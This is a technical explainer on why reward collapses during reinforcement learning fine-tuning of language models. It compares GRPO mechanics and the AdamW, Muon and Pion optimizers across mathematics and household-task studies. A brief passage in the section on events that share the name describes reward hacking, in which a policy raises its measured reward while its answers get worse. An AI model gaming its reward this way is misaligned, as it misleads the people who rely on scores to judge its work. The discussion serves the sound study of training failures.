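# Why reward collapses in reinforcement learning fine-tuning: the optimizer or the reward signal

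## What reward collapse is and where it can start

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model answers a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores the answers, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method to improve models at mathematics, programming, web search and other tasks whose results a program can check.

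Reward collapse is a lasting fall in the average score, or reward, after a period of learning. In a healthy run, the reward climbs steadily. Researchers have variously traced collapse to the optimizer, the learning rate, rounding errors, the formula that turns scores into gradients, and the scores themselves. Each of these acts at a different point in the training step.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of one). The policy therefore defines a probability distribution over answers. An answer sampled from it during training is called a rollout. If the model can use tools such as a search engine, the rollout includes the whole sequence of actions.

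*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method. The older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO replaces that estimate with a simpler baseline, the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

The step begins when inference software, which holds a copy of the policy, samples, say, eight answers to one mathematics question. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program then scores each answer, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running unit tests. The older method scores answers with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences. Suppose a program gives two of the eight answers a 1 and the other six a 0.

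The training software then turns scores into advantages. An advantage expresses how much better an answer did than the baseline:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The mean of the eight scores is 0.25. The average squared distance from it is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token gets the advantage of its answer, including the tokens of a sound first step in an answer that goes wrong later. The formula in Lambert's *Lecture 4*, part of a course on post-training, also divides by the group size, but the code beside it calls PyTorch's default standard deviation function, which divides by seven instead of eight and gives +1.62 and −0.54. This difference scales all eight advantages by the same factor and doesn't change their signs.

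From the advantages comes the loss, the quantity that the optimizer lowers:

L = −(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) + c · KL

G is the number of answers and Tᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i. The importance ratio ρᵢₜ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The loss falls when the probability of a token with a positive advantage rises, or when the probability of a token with a negative advantage falls. The optional last term penalises the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy (usually the model before this stage).

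The clip limits how far one batch of rollouts can move a token's probability. With ε = 0.2, once the ratio for a token from a correct answer passes 1.2, the minimum is fixed at 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, so the token contributes no gradient. A token from a wrong answer also stops contributing when its ratio falls below 0.8, but the clip does not apply when its ratio rises. If such a token has become three times as likely as when it was sampled, the minimum is the unclipped product, about −1.7, and the token's contribution to the gradient grows with the ratio without limit.

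Next, software computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The optimizer uses the gradient to change the weights. The system then copies the new weights to the sampling software, and the next step begins. Large systems often overlap sampling and training to keep the hardware busy, so the rollouts come from weights that are one or more updates old. Lambert considers slightly outdated rollouts usually harmless.

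DeepSeek's first GRPO run shows typical values for these settings. The team sampled 64 answers per question from a model with seven billion parameters, weighted the KL term at 0.04 and set the learning rate to one millionth. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The policy was updated only once after each round of sampling, so every ratio should have equalled 1 and the clip should never have taken effect, provided that the sampling and training software agreed on the probabilities. The eight advantages in the example sum to zero, so when all ratios are 1, the first part of the loss is zero on every batch. Only its gradient carries information, which makes the loss curve a poor measure of how well the run is going.

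### What the optimizer does with the gradient

A gradient has a direction and a size, and optimizers differ mostly in what they do with the size. Let W be a weight matrix, G its gradient and η the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has the simplest rule:

W ← W − ηG

A gradient a hundred times larger produces a step a hundred times larger, and a tiny gradient leaves the weight almost where it was.

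AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight. In the form that appears in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), without the correction for the first few steps, and leaving out a tiny constant in the divisor, the rule is:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)G and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)G²

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η m/√v

Here m averages recent gradients and v averages their squares. AdamW divides m by √v, so a weight whose gradients are consistently tiny moves about as far per step as one whose gradients are consistently large.

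A sudden change in gradient size does affect AdamW's steps. Suppose β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, which are common settings, and a weight's gradient has long been 1. If one gradient of 100 arrives, m jumps to 10.9 and √v to 3.3, so the step is 3.3 times its usual length, whereas SGD's would be 100 times. The excess in m fades over a few dozen steps, but the excess in v lasts far longer, so the weight moves more slowly for hundreds of steps, at first at about a third of its former pace. A bad batch therefore does less immediate damage under AdamW than under plain SGD, but it affects the optimizer's state for longer.

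The factor (1 − ηλ) is weight decay, the W in AdamW, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that adding a penalty on large weights to the loss, as common software did, amounts to weight decay under SGD but not under Adam, AdamW's predecessor. They moved the decay out of the gradient and applied it directly to the weights.

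Muon, the newest of these optimizers, treats the matrix as a whole. Any matrix breaks down into pairs of directions, one on the input side and one on the output side, each pair with a strength called its singular value. Muon computes a running sum M of gradients, breaks it down, and throws the strengths away:

M ← βM + G, with M = UΣVᵀ

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η s UVᵀ

Σ holds the singular values and s is a fixed scale factor. Muon discards the singular values and keeps only the directions, in practice using a short iterative approximation called Newton–Schulz instead of the exact decomposition (*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, 2026). Multiplying every gradient by a hundred therefore does not change the update. If M has one direction of strength 100 and another of strength 1, Muon moves the weights equally far along both, which is a concern when the weak direction contains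 mostly noise.

Muon's step size needs care because the same learning rate produces different step sizes under different optimizers. Step size is usually measured by update RMS, the root-mean-square change per parameter in one step. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives typical values, before multiplying by the learning rate, of 0.2 to 0.4 for AdamW and one divided by the square root of the matrix's longer side for raw Muon. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the Muon value is 1/64, or about 0.016, so raw Muon would move the weights 13 to 26 times less than AdamW at the same learning rate.

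Developers of large models correct for this. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), Moonlight and Kimi K2, two models from Moonshot AI, use a target of 0.2, and DeepSeek-V4 uses 0.18. The original version of Muon has no such target. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compares the two scale factors. For the square matrix above, the original factor is 1 and Moonlight's is 12.8. PyTorch, a standard software library for training neural networks, includes both and uses the original by default. Two teams can therefore both report using Muon at a learning rate of one millionth when one took steps about thirteen times as large as the other's. A Muon run also relies partly on AdamW, because Muon updates only the matrices in a model's hidden layers, while AdamW updates the token embeddings, the output layer and the other parameters.

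### Events that share the name

People use "collapse" for at least three different things that can happen to a run.

The simplest definition of reward collapse is that performance falls and stays down. Few definitions put numbers on this, but *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a study of training models to reason more briefly, does. It counts a run as collapsed when the average length of its reasoning drops below a threshold (500 tokens on the MATH-500 test) and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 consecutive steps. The minimum duration keeps a temporary dip from counting. The definition uses accuracy and length instead of reward, which is reasonable in that study because the reward combines the two, but it would miss a collapse in which the answers grew longer.

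A run can also stop learning without its reward falling. If all eight answers get the same score, each score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group yields no reward gradient. When this happens on nearly every prompt, the reward curve stays flat, at zero if the questions are too hard for the model and near the maximum if they are too easy. The weights may still drift a little because of the KL term, weight decay and the optimizer's running averages, but these scores contribute nothing to that drift. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an engineer's record of runs on one or a few graphics processors, calls this advantage collapse. For a reward stuck at zero, Verma first checks the spread of scores within each group and the code that extracts the final answer. The second check is useful because a parser that cannot find correct answers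 produces the same flat line as a model that cannot solve the problems.

In other runs, the measured reward stays high or keeps climbing while the answers get worse. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps as accuracy fell. This is usually reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without doing the intended task.

A high reward can also hide a loss of variety. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes policies that settle on a narrow set of high-scoring answers, so that the reward improves, the KL divergence levels off and checks on individual answers show no problem. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) attributes this narrowing to the objective, because expected reward is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the single best answer. Poor exploration and a badly specified reward make the narrowing worse, but it would happen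 even under a perfect reward. A more accurate scorer may therefore fix reward hacking without preventing the loss of variety.

"Reward collapse" also refers to a different problem, in reward models trained on rankings of answers. Song and colleagues (2023) found in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* that these models end up with the same distribution of scores for every prompt, even though an open-ended request should produce a wide range of scores and a factual question mostly high or low ones. This flaw arises while the reward model is being trained, before any policy learns from it. It could harm a later run, but it is not a fall in reward over time.

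### Where a fault can enter

*DeepSeekMath* describes training methods by the source of the data, the reward function, and the algorithm that turns rewards into a coefficient on the gradient. These cover the training step up to the gradient. The rest of the step also matters for tracing a collapse: the optimizer, the transfer of the weights, and the two pieces of software that are supposed to compute the same probabilities.

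| Part of the step | What can go wrong | What a test of this part must hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The sampler runs on old weights, or computes different token probabilities from the training software | Prompts, reward, loss and optimizer, while only the age of the weights or the number format changes |
| Scoring | The program misreads answers, or pays for something other than the task | The rollouts: score the same ones again with an independent check |
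| Advantages | All scores are equal, or trivial differences become large after division by a tiny standard deviation | The rollouts and their scores |
| Loss | The open side of the clip, an average that favours short or long answers, prompt tokens counted by mistake | The rollouts and their advantages |
| Gradient | A few tokens dominate, or rounding distorts small values | The loss, the optimizer and any limit on the gradient's size |
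| Optimizer | Steps are too large, or the rule enlarges noise | The starting model, the prompts and the loss, with the learning rate tuned separately for each optimizer |
| Copying weights back | The copy arrives late, incomplete or in a coarser number format | The trained weights: compare the answers of the copy with those of the original |

Several of these faults raise no error message. Lambert's list of silent bugs includes prompt tokens in the loss, a reward attached to the wrong token and a loss computed over padding. With each of these, training continues while the model learns the wrong thing. The effect of averaging in the loss is also easy to overlook. Dividing by the answer length Tᵢ gives each token in a five-token answer a weight of 0.20 and each token in a ten-token answer a weight of 0.10, so the loss treats long and short answers differently before the optimizer is involved.

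### Why the reward curve does not name the cause

A fault anywhere in the training loop changes the policy, which then generates the next rollouts, and worse rollouts get lower scores. The reward curve records only those scores, so a parser that starts to fail and a learning rate that is too high can produce the same curve.

Researchers who use GRPO to train search agents, models that answer questions using a search engine, have repeatedly seen reward drop suddenly. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews two existing explanations. The first is training-inference mismatch, the difference between the token probabilities that the sampling and training software compute. The second is wrong answers to which the policy gives very low probability. Deng, Li and colleagues argue that neither explains why PPO stays comparatively stable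 on the same kind of task. They propose instead that GRPO's updates lower the probability of correct answers along with that of wrong ones.

In the run they chart, the probability of correct answers stagnated and then declined from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward was rising. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the gradient exploded and the reward fell. Someone who saw only the reward curve would have looked for a fault near step 120, and someone who also saw the gradient might have blamed the explosion, but by the team's measurements the problem had started at least 60 steps earlier.

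The paper's best evidence for the cause is a test on single updates. For each question, the researchers reset the model to the same weights, applied one GRPO update and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. With models from steps 120 to 140, it fell on more than half of the questions. Because the test starts from fixed weights and fixed rollouts, the result cannot be due to sampler drift or to damage building up within the test. The researchers also added a penalty that applies only where an answer's probability falls, and training became stable. This supports their explanation less than it appears to, because such a penalty also restrains the policy in general, which might prevent a collapse that began somewhere else.

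Other measurements help narrow down the cause, though they too are symptoms. Lambert suggests watching the KL divergence, the share of clipped tokens, the length of answers and the entropy of the policy (how evenly it spreads its probability), with rough warning levels such as a KL divergence above 10 or more than half of all tokens clipped. A policy may change too fast because the learning rate is high, because a few tokens have very large importance ratios, or because something easy has begun to receive high reward.

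To show that one part of the training step causes collapse, an experimenter has to change only that part and check whether the collapse appears and disappears with it. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* reports such a test. All runs used GRPO with the same bonus for brief correct answers, weighted at 0.3, and differed in how strongly the reward penalised the length of wrong answers. Runs collapsed with the penalty at 0.01 (by step 800), 0.05 and 0.10, but not at zero. The penalty on wrong answers therefore made the difference in that set-up. The test doesn't show whether a smaller learning rate or another optimizer would have prevented collapse under the same penalty, and collapse may well require two conditions at once.

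Comparisons between optimizers are harder to control. SGD, AdamW and Muon scale their steps very differently, so giving them the same learning rate doesn't make the comparison fair. Each needs its own learning rate search, or at least a match in update RMS. The starting model may matter too. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that models pretrained with AdamW consistently did better when they were also fine-tuned with AdamW, whereas neither optimizer had a consistent advantage on models pretrained with Muon. Their models had at most 600 million parameters and the fine-tuning was supervised, on fixed examples, so the finding may not carry over to reinforcement learning. It is still a reason to be wary of any optimizer comparison that uses a single base model.

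After the first update, two optimizers have produced different policies, and each then learns from its own rollouts. No choice of settings removes this difficulty. Stored rollouts would keep the data identical, but they would also remove the loop that makes collapse possible. The remaining option is to repeat the whole run with several random seeds. In the brevity experiment, larger penalties did not always bring the collapse sooner, which the study attributes to fluctuations early in training. If chance can shift the onset that much, one surviving run and one collapsed run are weak evidence that the optimizers differ. The evaluation also needs enough questions, because Verma's ranking from a 36-sample evaluation changed order at 500 samples.

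## Muon and AdamW on mathematics problems

Muon has done well in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Models trained with AdamW learned, while those trained with Muon ended with accuracy near zero. The paper attributes this failure to the way Muon treats noise in the gradient. Later measurements support part of that explanation, but Muon's steps may also have been the wrong size.

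### Eight settings, three optimizers

The team trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and on levels 3 to 5 of MATH, which contains competition problems. They used two training methods, GRPO and Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization (GMPO). GMPO takes the geometric mean of the importance ratios of an answer's tokens, so a single extreme ratio counts for less. For each of the eight combinations of model, problem set and training method, they ran AdamW, Muon and Pion, a variant of Muon that they designed.

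Runs in the same setting differed only in the optimizer. On MATH, training lasted 80 steps, each using eight answers to each of 128 questions. On GSM8K, it lasted 40 steps, each using five answers to each of 1,024 questions.

Accuracy on test problems rose with AdamW, and it rose faster with Pion in all eight settings. With Muon, accuracy stayed near zero and was often below that of the starting model. In the GRPO run on MATH with the smaller model, Muon's accuracy fell from its starting level to almost zero, within the first few steps according to the project page, *Pion* (2026). Since Muon's accuracy was often but not always below the starting level, some of its runs may have failed to learn rather than collapsed.

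Muon failed under both training methods, so GRPO's way of averaging importance ratios cannot be the whole cause. A broken Muon implementation also looks unlikely. When the same team trained robot controllers to imitate recorded demonstrations, Muon reached a 97.0% success rate on one set of tasks after 1,500 steps, compared with 32.2% for AdamW.

### Signal and noise in the gradient

A gradient computed from one batch of answers is only an estimate, and another batch would give a somewhat different one. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the part that all batches share with the part that varies:

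SNR(G) = ‖E[G]‖² / E[ ‖G − E[G]‖² ]

E is the average over batches, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. At a ratio of 1/100, the typical random deviation is ten times as large as the average gradient.

Fan and colleagues measured this ratio while training the smaller model with AdamW and found it much lower under GRPO than under supervised fine-tuning throughout training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a given answer, with a target for every token, whereas GRPO gives a single score to an answer of up to 3,000 tokens.

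They also derive an approximate formula for the gap:

SNR(supervised) / SNR(GRPO) ≈ ‖s‖² / (κ ‖Δ‖²)

Here s is the average gradient of a token's log-probability, and Δ is the difference between the average gradients of correct and wrong answers. For large groups, κ is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers, so κ is 0.25 when the model solves half of its attempts and 0.0475 when it solves one in twenty. GRPO's gradient is therefore especially noisy when the questions are far too hard or far too easy, or when correct and wrong answers push the weights in similar directions. Clipping also widens the gap, by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 if it removes 20% of the tokens. The derivation assumes that the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated, which is doubtful for text, but the measured gap doesn't depend on that assumption.

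Noise in the gradient can explain Muon's failure only if the noise and the signal lie in different directions. Fan and colleagues argue that the signal sits in a few directions with large singular values, while the noise spreads over many directions with small ones.

Suppose that a gradient is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix (2,048 is the width of Qwen3-1.7B's hidden layers) with zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. The first diagonal entry is 3 in every batch. The other 2,047 are +0.1 or −0.1 at random:

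G = diag(3, ±0.1, ±0.1, …, ±0.1)

The signal has a squared length of 9 and the noise has one of 2,047 × 0.01 = 20.5, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.44. In total there is more noise than signal, but the signal is thirty times as strong as the noise in any single direction, and it makes up 31% of the gradient's squared length. Muon then sets every singular value to 1:

UVᵀ = diag(1, ±1, ±1, …, ±1)

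The signal now makes up 1/2,048 of the squared length, or about 0.05%. Averaging gradients over time doesn't help much. The random signs partly cancel in the momentum, but Muon scales whatever remains back up to 1.

AdamW also enlarges the noise, but less than Muon does. In this diagonal example, the noise's random signs partly cancel in AdamW's running average of gradients but not in its running average of squared gradients. With β₁ = 0.9, a noise entry therefore moves about 0.23 for every 1 that the signal moves. The signal then makes up only about 0.9% of the update's squared length, though that is eighteen times its share under Muon. If real gradients look anything like this, AdamW's success means that a policy can tolerate a lot of noise if the steps are small enough for the noise to average out.

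For the mathematics runs, Fan and colleagues report a single ratio for a whole matrix, which cannot show where the noise lies. Chen, Zhao and Wen (2026), in *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined the singular values themselves. They trained Qwen3-1.7B using GRPO with AdamW and counted how many directions it took to capture a fixed share of the gradient's squared length. After a brief early phase, the count fell steadily, meaning that the gradient became concentrated in fewer directions. This did not happen in supervised fine-tuning, and replacing the real rewards with random ones removed most of the effect. The growing concentration therefore depends largely on informative rewards, as Fan and colleagues' account would predict, although the remaining directions may also contain some signal.

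### Pion's filter and the reversed filter

Muon's Newton–Schulz approximation divides the momentum matrix by its Frobenius norm, which puts every singular value between 0 and 1, and then applies a polynomial five times. Each application leaves the directions alone and changes each singular value σ separately. Muon's polynomial drives them all towards 1. Pion keeps the five applications but uses two different polynomials:

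Promotion: σ → 1.875σ − 1.25σ³ + 0.375σ⁵

Suppression: σ → 2.5σ³ − 1.5σ⁵

Promotion and suppression both leave a value of 1 unchanged. Promotion raises all values below 1, nearly doubling the smallest, and preserves their order. Suppression has no linear term, so its output for small values is roughly proportional to their cube. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.0025 after one application and practically zero after two. Suppression moves values above √(2/3), or about 0.82, towards 1 and values below it towards 0. In the mathematics runs, Pion applied promotion at most twice and suppression for the remaining three to five steps.

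Pion also processed each attention head separately in these runs. A head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer, and pretraining leaves different heads with weights of different sizes. When Pion processed whole matrices instead, it gave all heads nearly equal updates and did worse than AdamW. Muon collapsed whether or not it processed the heads separately, so Fan and colleagues consider the filter the main reason for Pion's stability and separate processing a secondary improvement.

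They also found a higher signal-to-noise ratio in Pion's gradients than in AdamW's. This is weak evidence for the filter, because their formula makes the ratio depend on how many answers are correct. If a policy quickly goes from solving almost none of its questions to solving half, its ratio will rise under any optimizer.

To test whether the direction of the filter matters, Fan and colleagues built a reversed version, Low-pass Muon, which removes the large singular values and raises the small ones. When they trained the smaller model with it on GSM8K, using GRPO, accuracy stayed at its starting level. They conclude that Pion works because it keeps the large singular values.

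That conclusion seems right about learning, since a policy that never moved along the strongest directions learned nothing. But the result fits badly with the paper's explanation of the collapse. Low-pass Muon removes singular values above half the Frobenius norm. The squared singular values sum to the squared norm, so at most three singular values can exceed half the norm. Low-pass Muon therefore removed no more than three directions per matrix and kept the entire noisy tail. If amplified noise destroys the policy, Low-pass Muon should have destroyed it too.

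Two explanations could reconcile the results. The reversed filter may have amplified the faintest noise less than Muon does, since it multiplies the smallest values by about 83 over its five steps, while Muon multiplies them by about 485. Or GSM8K with the smaller model may be one of the settings in which Muon never fell below its starting accuracy, in which case both optimizers failed to learn rather than collapsed. Running Low-pass Muon on MATH, where Muon clearly collapsed, would be more informative.

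### How large were the steps?

The appendix lists a learning rate of one millionth for all three optimizers and reports no search over learning rates or repeated runs with different seeds. That learning rate is common for AdamW in reinforcement learning, but Muon's step also depends on a scale factor, which the update rule printed by Fan and colleagues does not include. The table gives Muon's step for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix under three possible scale factors. For comparison, AdamW's step is typically 0.2 to 0.4 millionths.

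| Factor applied to Muon's update | Update RMS at a learning rate of one millionth | Compared with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| None, as printed | 0.022 millionths | 9 to 18 times smaller |
| 0.2 × √2,048, Moonlight's rule | 0.2 millionths | The same, or half |
| 2.0 × √2,048, a possible reading of the published code's settings | 2 millionths | 5 to 10 times larger |

If the printed rule is taken literally, the weights would have moved by at most 1.8 millionths on average over 80 steps. For a weight of 0.02, which is a typical size, that is a change of about a hundredth of one percent, far smaller than the change from which AdamW learned. It is very hard to see how such a small change could take a working model to zero accuracy, however noisy its direction.

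More probably, the code multiplied the update by a scale factor that the paper doesn't mention. The instructions for Fan and colleagues' published code give Pion a default scale factor of 2.0 and a learning rate of 1e-5, and a remark about attention heads implies that the scale depends on the longer side of the matrix. If the 2.0 replaces Moonlight's 0.2, and if the Muon runs also used it, Muon's steps were five to ten times the size of AdamW's, which would be enough to explain the collapse. Both conditions are guesses, since the instructions give no scale for the Muon baseline.

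The comparison between Muon and Pion has a related problem. If 50 of 2,048 directions carry signal, removing the other 1,998 leaves the signal untouched but makes the update √(2,048/50) ≈ 6.4 times shorter. If Muon then collapses and the filtered version learns, the reason could be either the removal of noise or the shorter step.

Pion's actual filter is stricter than this. With no promotion steps, it keeps only singular values above about 0.82 of the Frobenius norm. The cutoff falls to about 0.52 with one promotion step and 0.30 with two. The squares of these fractions sum to 1 across all directions, so at most one, three or eleven directions can pass, respectively. A Muon update with 2,048 directions has a length of 45, while Pion's can be no longer than about 3.3, so under the published rules Pion's step is at least 13 times shorter at the same learning rate. The gap is smaller in attention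 layers, where the limit applies to each head. Splitting a matrix into 16 heads allows an update up to four times as long, so the benefit of treating heads separately also comes with a change in step size.

A scale factor in the code could close or widen these gaps. A cleaner test would give both optimizers the same update RMS, or run Muon at a learning rate reduced by the same factor as Pion's step. If Muon learned with smaller steps, the step size would have caused the collapse, although Pion might still learn faster per step. If Muon collapsed at every learning rate high enough to change the policy, the evidence that noise caused the collapse would be much stronger.

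### Muon with a tuned learning rate

Chen and colleagues come closer to such a test. They trained the base versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on competition problems for 300 steps, using GRPO with 16 answers per question. For each optimizer, they tried five learning rates between 1e-6 and 2e-5 and kept the one with the best final training accuracy. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

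| Optimizer | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 22.2 | 35.8 | 39.8 |
| Muon | 2.3 | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| SGD | 2.0 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| GaLore | 22.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Ares | 27.2 | 38.5 | 42.1 |

Muon's poor result therefore appears in a second team's runs and persists after some tuning. How thorough that tuning was depends on the scale factor. If Chen and colleagues used Muon without one, their highest learning rate gave an update RMS of about 0.44 millionths on the 1.7B model, close to that of AdamW at a rate of one millionth. The lower rates would have given smaller updates, and the weights may never have changed enough for the model to learn. If they used a large factor, even their lowest rate may have been too high.

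Chen and colleagues describe Muon and SGD as collapsing, but the scores could also mean that the models learned nothing with either optimizer. The two optimizers finished within two points of each other at every model size, and both did better on larger models. We would expect this pattern if they had barely changed the base models, because two very different optimizers would be less likely to damage three models to the same extent. Comparing these scores with the accuracy of the untrained models under the same test conditions would settle the question.

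The other two optimizers in the table limit the number of directions in each update. GaLore fixes that number in advance, at 64 here. Ares, which Chen and colleagues designed for RLVR, starts from the same limit and adjusts the number at each step according to how concentrated the gradient is. It then applies AdamW's rule to what remains of the gradient, without first setting the surviving singular values to 1 as Muon and Pion do.

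If noise in the weaker directions were harmful under any optimizer, discarding those directions should help a lot. GaLore, which discards them, did about as well as AdamW on two models and three points worse on the third. Ares, which also restricts directions, gained between 2.3 and 5.0 points. When Chen and colleagues removed this restriction from Ares, its average on the smallest model fell from 27.2 to 2.7. The extra directions alone can't explain that drop, because AdamW also updates in every direction and scored 22.2 on the same model. They must do their damage in combination with something else in the optimizer. Good candidates are equal treatment of all singular values and an unsuitable step size.

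Some informal evidence favours step size as the explanation. Jen Wei's forum post *Sharing field notes from a small-scale GRPO + Muon experiment* describes four ways in which such training failed. When she reran Muon with a lower learning rate and a more conservative scale factor, the model recovered the required answer format and produced correct step-by-step solutions on a small set of test questions. She concludes that a model can learn with Muon under GRPO within a narrow range of settings, and that the difficulty is retaining what it learns. The evaluation was tiny, and the post gives no accuracy figures. She changed the learning rate and the scale together, but this matters less because both changes shorten the step. A shorter step would also reduce any damage from noise, so her result doesn't rule out Fan and colleagues' explanation.

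Wei later tried a different remedy, a modification of Muon called *Hopper* that applies the polynomial once instead of five times and adds variance normalisation. One application multiplies the smallest singular values by only 3.4, so strong directions stay much stronger than weak ones. She trained a model with about half a billion parameters and compared Hopper after 200 steps with Adam after 400. The model trained with Hopper correctly answered that towels drying side by side take no longer than one towel, which the Adam model got wrong, but it made an arithmetic error on a question the Adam model got right. Later Hopper checkpoints also got the towel question wrong. Two questions are far too few to rank optimizers, and Hopper changes both the step size and the treatment of weak directions at once.

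Neither Fan and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report a run in which Muon's update RMS matched AdamW's. A matched-step control exists for household tasks, where Muon has trained agents successfully.

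## Muon, AdamW and the learning rate on household tasks

Muon's record is better on tasks where the model acts in a simulated environment. In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models on household tasks and found that Muon usually did at least as well as AdamW. They also raised AdamW's learning rate, changing nothing else, until training failed.

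The tasks come from ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house. The model reads a description of its surroundings and replies with a command, such as opening a cupboard or picking something up. An attempt lasts at most 50 commands. The model receives a reward only if it completes the task, and it receives a small penalty for invalid commands.

With one reward at the end of a long attempt, it is hard to tell which commands helped. Ruan and colleagues tried three ways of sharing out the credit. GRPO gives every command the advantage of the whole attempt. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) also finds situations that several attempts passed through and compares the commands issued there:

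A = A(attempt) + ω A(command)

The weight ω is 1 in the main runs. GraphGPO joins the attempts into a map of situations and credits commands that bring the agent closer to the goal.

The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 200 updates, using eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update. AdamW's standard learning rate was 1e-6, and Muon ran at 1e-5 or 3e-5. Muon updated only the hidden matrices, which hold about 72% of the smallest model's parameters, while AdamW updated the rest at 1e-6. All runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01.

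### Results with five seeds

The main measure is late success, the share of test tasks the model solves, averaged over the evaluations from update 175 to update 200. The table shows Muon's late success minus AdamW's for the smallest model. Each value is an average over five seeds, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Credit method | Muon at 1e-5 | Muon at 3e-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.095 (0.009 to 0.182) | +0.110 (−0.034 to 0.254) |
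| GiGPO | +0.027 (−0.186 to 0.239) | +0.237 (0.035 to 0.439) |
| GraphGPO | +0.123 (0.075 to 0.170) | +0.110 (0.034 to 0.187) |

Muon did better on average in all six comparisons, and four of the intervals exclude zero. The intervals are wide because there are only five seeds and the runs vary a lot. A sign test on the fifteen pairs of runs at the higher Muon rate, pooled across the three methods, gives p = 0.001, which corresponds to Muon winning fourteen of them. The gains are large for GRPO because AdamW solved only about 10% of the tasks with it.

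These differences all use AdamW at 1e-6 as the baseline. A better learning rate for AdamW could shrink them, and with the largest model it did. The next table shows the 3B model under GraphGPO, including a run with AdamW at three times the standard rate.

| Optimizer and learning rate | Late success | Average success over the whole run | Updates to reach 75% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 1e-6 | 0.945 | 0.792 | 65 |
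| AdamW, 3e-6 | 0.940 | 0.853 | 40 |
| Muon, 1e-5 | 0.930 | 0.804 | 60 |
| Muon, 3e-5 | 0.936 | 0.856 | 30 |

All four runs ended at about the same level. Muon at 3e-5 learned much faster than AdamW at 1e-6, but tuning AdamW removed nearly all of that lead except in the first few dozen updates.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Muon's advantage over AdamW depended on how much room AdamW left for improvement. Under GRPO, AdamW reached a late success of 0.598, while Muon reached 0.81 at both learning rates. Under GiGPO, AdamW solved 93% of the tasks, and Muon improved faster but finished one or two percentage points lower.

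The comparison across model sizes is less reliable than the five-seed results. Its scores for the smallest model, which rise from 0.290 to 0.546, match those the first version of *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* gave for a single seed. Ruan and colleagues report no spread for the two larger models.

Ruan and colleagues also trained the smallest model on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. Under GiGPO, AdamW at 1e-6 ended with 0.8% of purchases exactly right, compared with 16.8% for Muon at 1e-5 and 68.9% for Muon at 3e-5. AdamW's score barely changed during training, and they report no other AdamW learning rate for WebShop, so its steps may have been too small for this task.

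### Raising AdamW's learning rate

On ALFWorld, Ruan and colleagues varied AdamW's learning rate but kept momentum, warmup, gradient clipping and the KL penalty fixed. The table gives the smallest model's mean success late in training, with the best run in brackets.

| AdamW's learning rate | GiGPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 0.345 (0.448) | 0.105 (0.161) |
| 3e-6 | 0.282 (0.628) | 0.087 (0.124) |
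| 5e-6 | 0.073 (0.099) | 0.051 (0.062) |
| 1e-5 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 3e-5 | 0 (0) | not tested |

Under GiGPO, results at a learning rate of 3e-6 vary widely between runs. One run reached 0.628, better than any run at 1e-6, while another reached only 0.026. At 5e-6, GiGPO loses most of its success and GRPO loses about half. At 1e-5, success falls to zero under both methods.

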